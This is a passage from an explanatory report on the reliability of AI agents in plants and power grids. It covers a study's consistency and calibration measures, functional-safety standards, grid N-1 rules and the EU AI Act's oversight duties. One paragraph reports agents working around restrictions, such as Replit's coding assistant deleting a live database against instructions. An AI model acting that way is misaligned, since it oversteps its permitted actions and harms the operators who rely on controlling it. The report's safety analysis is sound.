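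Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested models on a task closer to plant operation. The models had to plan a sequence of steps through 180 randomly generated process diagrams, and software checked each plan. OpenAI's GPT-4o found a valid plan in every case within five retries. That result depended on the checker, which worked because the diagram defined exactly which steps were allowed. In a real plant, a checker can test only for hazards that someone has written down, and a plan can follow every written rule and still be wrong because a valve has stuck.

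### Four measures of an unreliable agent

A success rate leaves out several things an analyst would need to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured these in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The study, first released in February 2026, now covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tested on 165 research tasks involving web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. None of the tasks involved a plant, so the results describe the agents' general behavior and can't be used as a failure rate for industrial use.

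**Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. The researchers ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, while another has a 90% chance on every task. Both are right 90% of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.64. An engineer could keep the first agent away from the task it can't do. The second has only a 59% chance of getting five tasks in a row right, and passing a test once says little about its next attempt.

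Outcome consistency was low across all the models. Their results varied even with deliberate randomness set to zero, where the model allowed it, because of small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic. In practice, a language-model agent is not close to the fixed function that Pai describes, though a frozen image classifier can be.

**Robustness** is whether performance holds up when conditions change. The researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, renamed and rearranged data, and reworded the instructions. Most agents performed well despite the technical faults, but some did noticeably worse with reworded instructions. This weakness is a problem for a control-room adviser because two operators will seldom describe the same alarm in the same words.

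**Predictability** is whether an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. Recent models have become better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence they are right about 80% of the time. But an agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated and never gives a useful warning. Operators need the agent to be less confident when it is wrong. On the research tasks this ability hadn't noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse. Operators who follow the agencies' advice to switch to a non-AI system when outputs fall below a threshold therefore can't rely on the agent's stated confidence. They have to base the threshold on the process itself, such as a limit on flow or temperature, measured by a separate instrument.

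Safety, in the study's narrow sense, is how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm results. The newest models broke them much less often, and most violations were not severe. Rabanser and colleagues leave this measure out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the rest. LOPA is similar in that analysts start from one particular accident and estimate how often it will happen.

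Over 24 months, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, with moderate progress on customer service and hardly any on the research tasks. Stronger models have come out since, but in this study more capable models weren't reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do the same task.

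Agents have also worked around restrictions. Replit's coding assistant, for example, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Failure rates for random faults don't capture this danger, which is the one in the last row of the heater table. An instruction not to touch the shutdown function is weak protection, so the plant should give the agent no connection that would let it change that function.

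### Standards still in preparation

IEC 61508, the parent standard of IEC 61511, sets out how to design safety functions that use electronics and software. The current edition dates from 2010 and was not written with trained models in mind. A third edition should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

The new edition will say something about AI, but will mostly send the reader elsewhere. A 2025 draft published for comment by BSI, the British standards body, sorts software into technology classes. The classes come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report mentioned earlier:

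- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards.
- Class II is AI for which existing standards aren't enough, but for which engineers can identify other methods that fill the gap.
- Class III is AI for which nobody can yet identify such methods.

The draft applies to class I, and to class II only together with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope clause doesn't mention class III. A small network with three inputs, which engineers can test across its whole range, might fit class II. A general-purpose language model looks more like class III, because nobody can list its possible inputs or specify the right output for each in advance.

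TS 22440 is unfinished too. ISO says the first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that protect AI systems, and for AI used as a design tool. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed a round of voting and comments. An owner who wants to put a trained model inside a shutdown function today therefore has little to certify it against. The existing standard can be used if the owner instead puts the model in the control system and leaves the shutdown function alone, provided the analysis allows for how often the AI will fail.

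### A grid has less time

Power grid operators often do not have the plant operator's 20 minutes, because a short circuit can destabilise a region within seconds. Protective relays disconnect faulty equipment in a fraction of a second, and other automatic devices cut off some customers if the grid's frequency falls too far. These devices correspond to the plant's shutdown function. People work on a slower cycle, rerouting power and changing generators' output to prepare the grid for the next fault.

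Grid operators usually follow a rule known as N-1, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major component, such as a line or a large generator. The requirement is the same whether a person or an AI makes the decisions. In North America, the reliability organisation NERC also requires grid operators to assess the state of the system at least every 30 minutes. Real-time control positions must be staffed by certified people, so an AI can advise them but can't be certified to take their place.

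N-1 protects fairly well against an AI that makes one mistake at a time. If the AI wrongly disconnects a line, the grid should survive, as it would after a lightning strike. The rule is weaker against an AI that makes the same mistake in many places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid can withstand the sudden loss of 1,300 megawatts, and that one company's model manages 300,000 home batteries that each supply 5 kilowatts. If the model shuts them all off at once, the grid loses 1,500 megawatts. An analysis that considers one component at a time would miss this common-cause failure, because losing a single battery doesn't matter to the grid.

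Researchers test learned grid controllers mainly in simulation, for example in competitions run by the French grid operator RTE, where a program may act every five minutes, or 2,016 times in a simulated week. To have a 99% chance of getting through the week without a blackout, the program can make an error that causes one in only about one decision in 200,000. At that rate, a real grid would still black out about every two years. A flawless run of 24 simulated weeks would show with 95% confidence only that blackouts happen less than once every eight weeks. Simulations can run far longer than that, but as with the aircraft encounters, the results are only as good as the mix of situations in the simulator.

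### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not on that list, though some of their equipment may fall under the Act's separate rules for AI in regulated products.

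Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backups or fail-safe plans.

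These duties match much of what the security agencies advise, but they will be binding. Like that advice, they don't specify failure rates. "Appropriate" accuracy could mean one failure a year or one in a thousand years, depending on the protective layers around the AI. A stop button only helps if stopping is safe and somebody has time to press it. Neither is true for an AI balancing a grid from second to second, unless a conventional controller takes over.

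The duties for infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and moved the start for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The main reason was that the technical standards detailing the requirements weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

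The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the definition excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimising performance or assisting users, but it still covers any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Without the second rule, the maker of a controller could avoid the definition by describing it as a tool for saving energy.

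Draft guidelines show how hard it is to draw this line. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls them a "narrow gateway", because an infrastructure system must meet several conditions at once to count as high-risk. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include these:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
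| Anomaly detector that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | It supports decisions about critical functions |
| Anomaly detector whose findings a grid operator checks | No | It only enriches the operator's decision |
| Forecaster of grid imbalances 15 minutes ahead | No | No direct link to harm |
| Maintenance predictor for gas pipelines | No | Independent safety systems keep working |

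The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart because supporting a decision is nearly the same as enriching one. The European Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and lead to malfunctions in the electricity supply, but it still excludes the forecasting system.

The pipeline example follows the same reasoning as LOPA, which is that the AI doesn't need to be as reliable when there is independent protection. This works for a maintenance tool, because the tool adds little to how often the protection has to act. It would not work for a controller, since the second row of the heater table shows accidents becoming ten times as frequent with every layer still in place.

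Owners also have a reason to install systems early. Cooley explains that if a provider lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before the duties start, it may keep selling identical units without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Many more plants and grids could therefore install a controller already on sale in November 2027 without the oversight and robustness that the law will require of new models.
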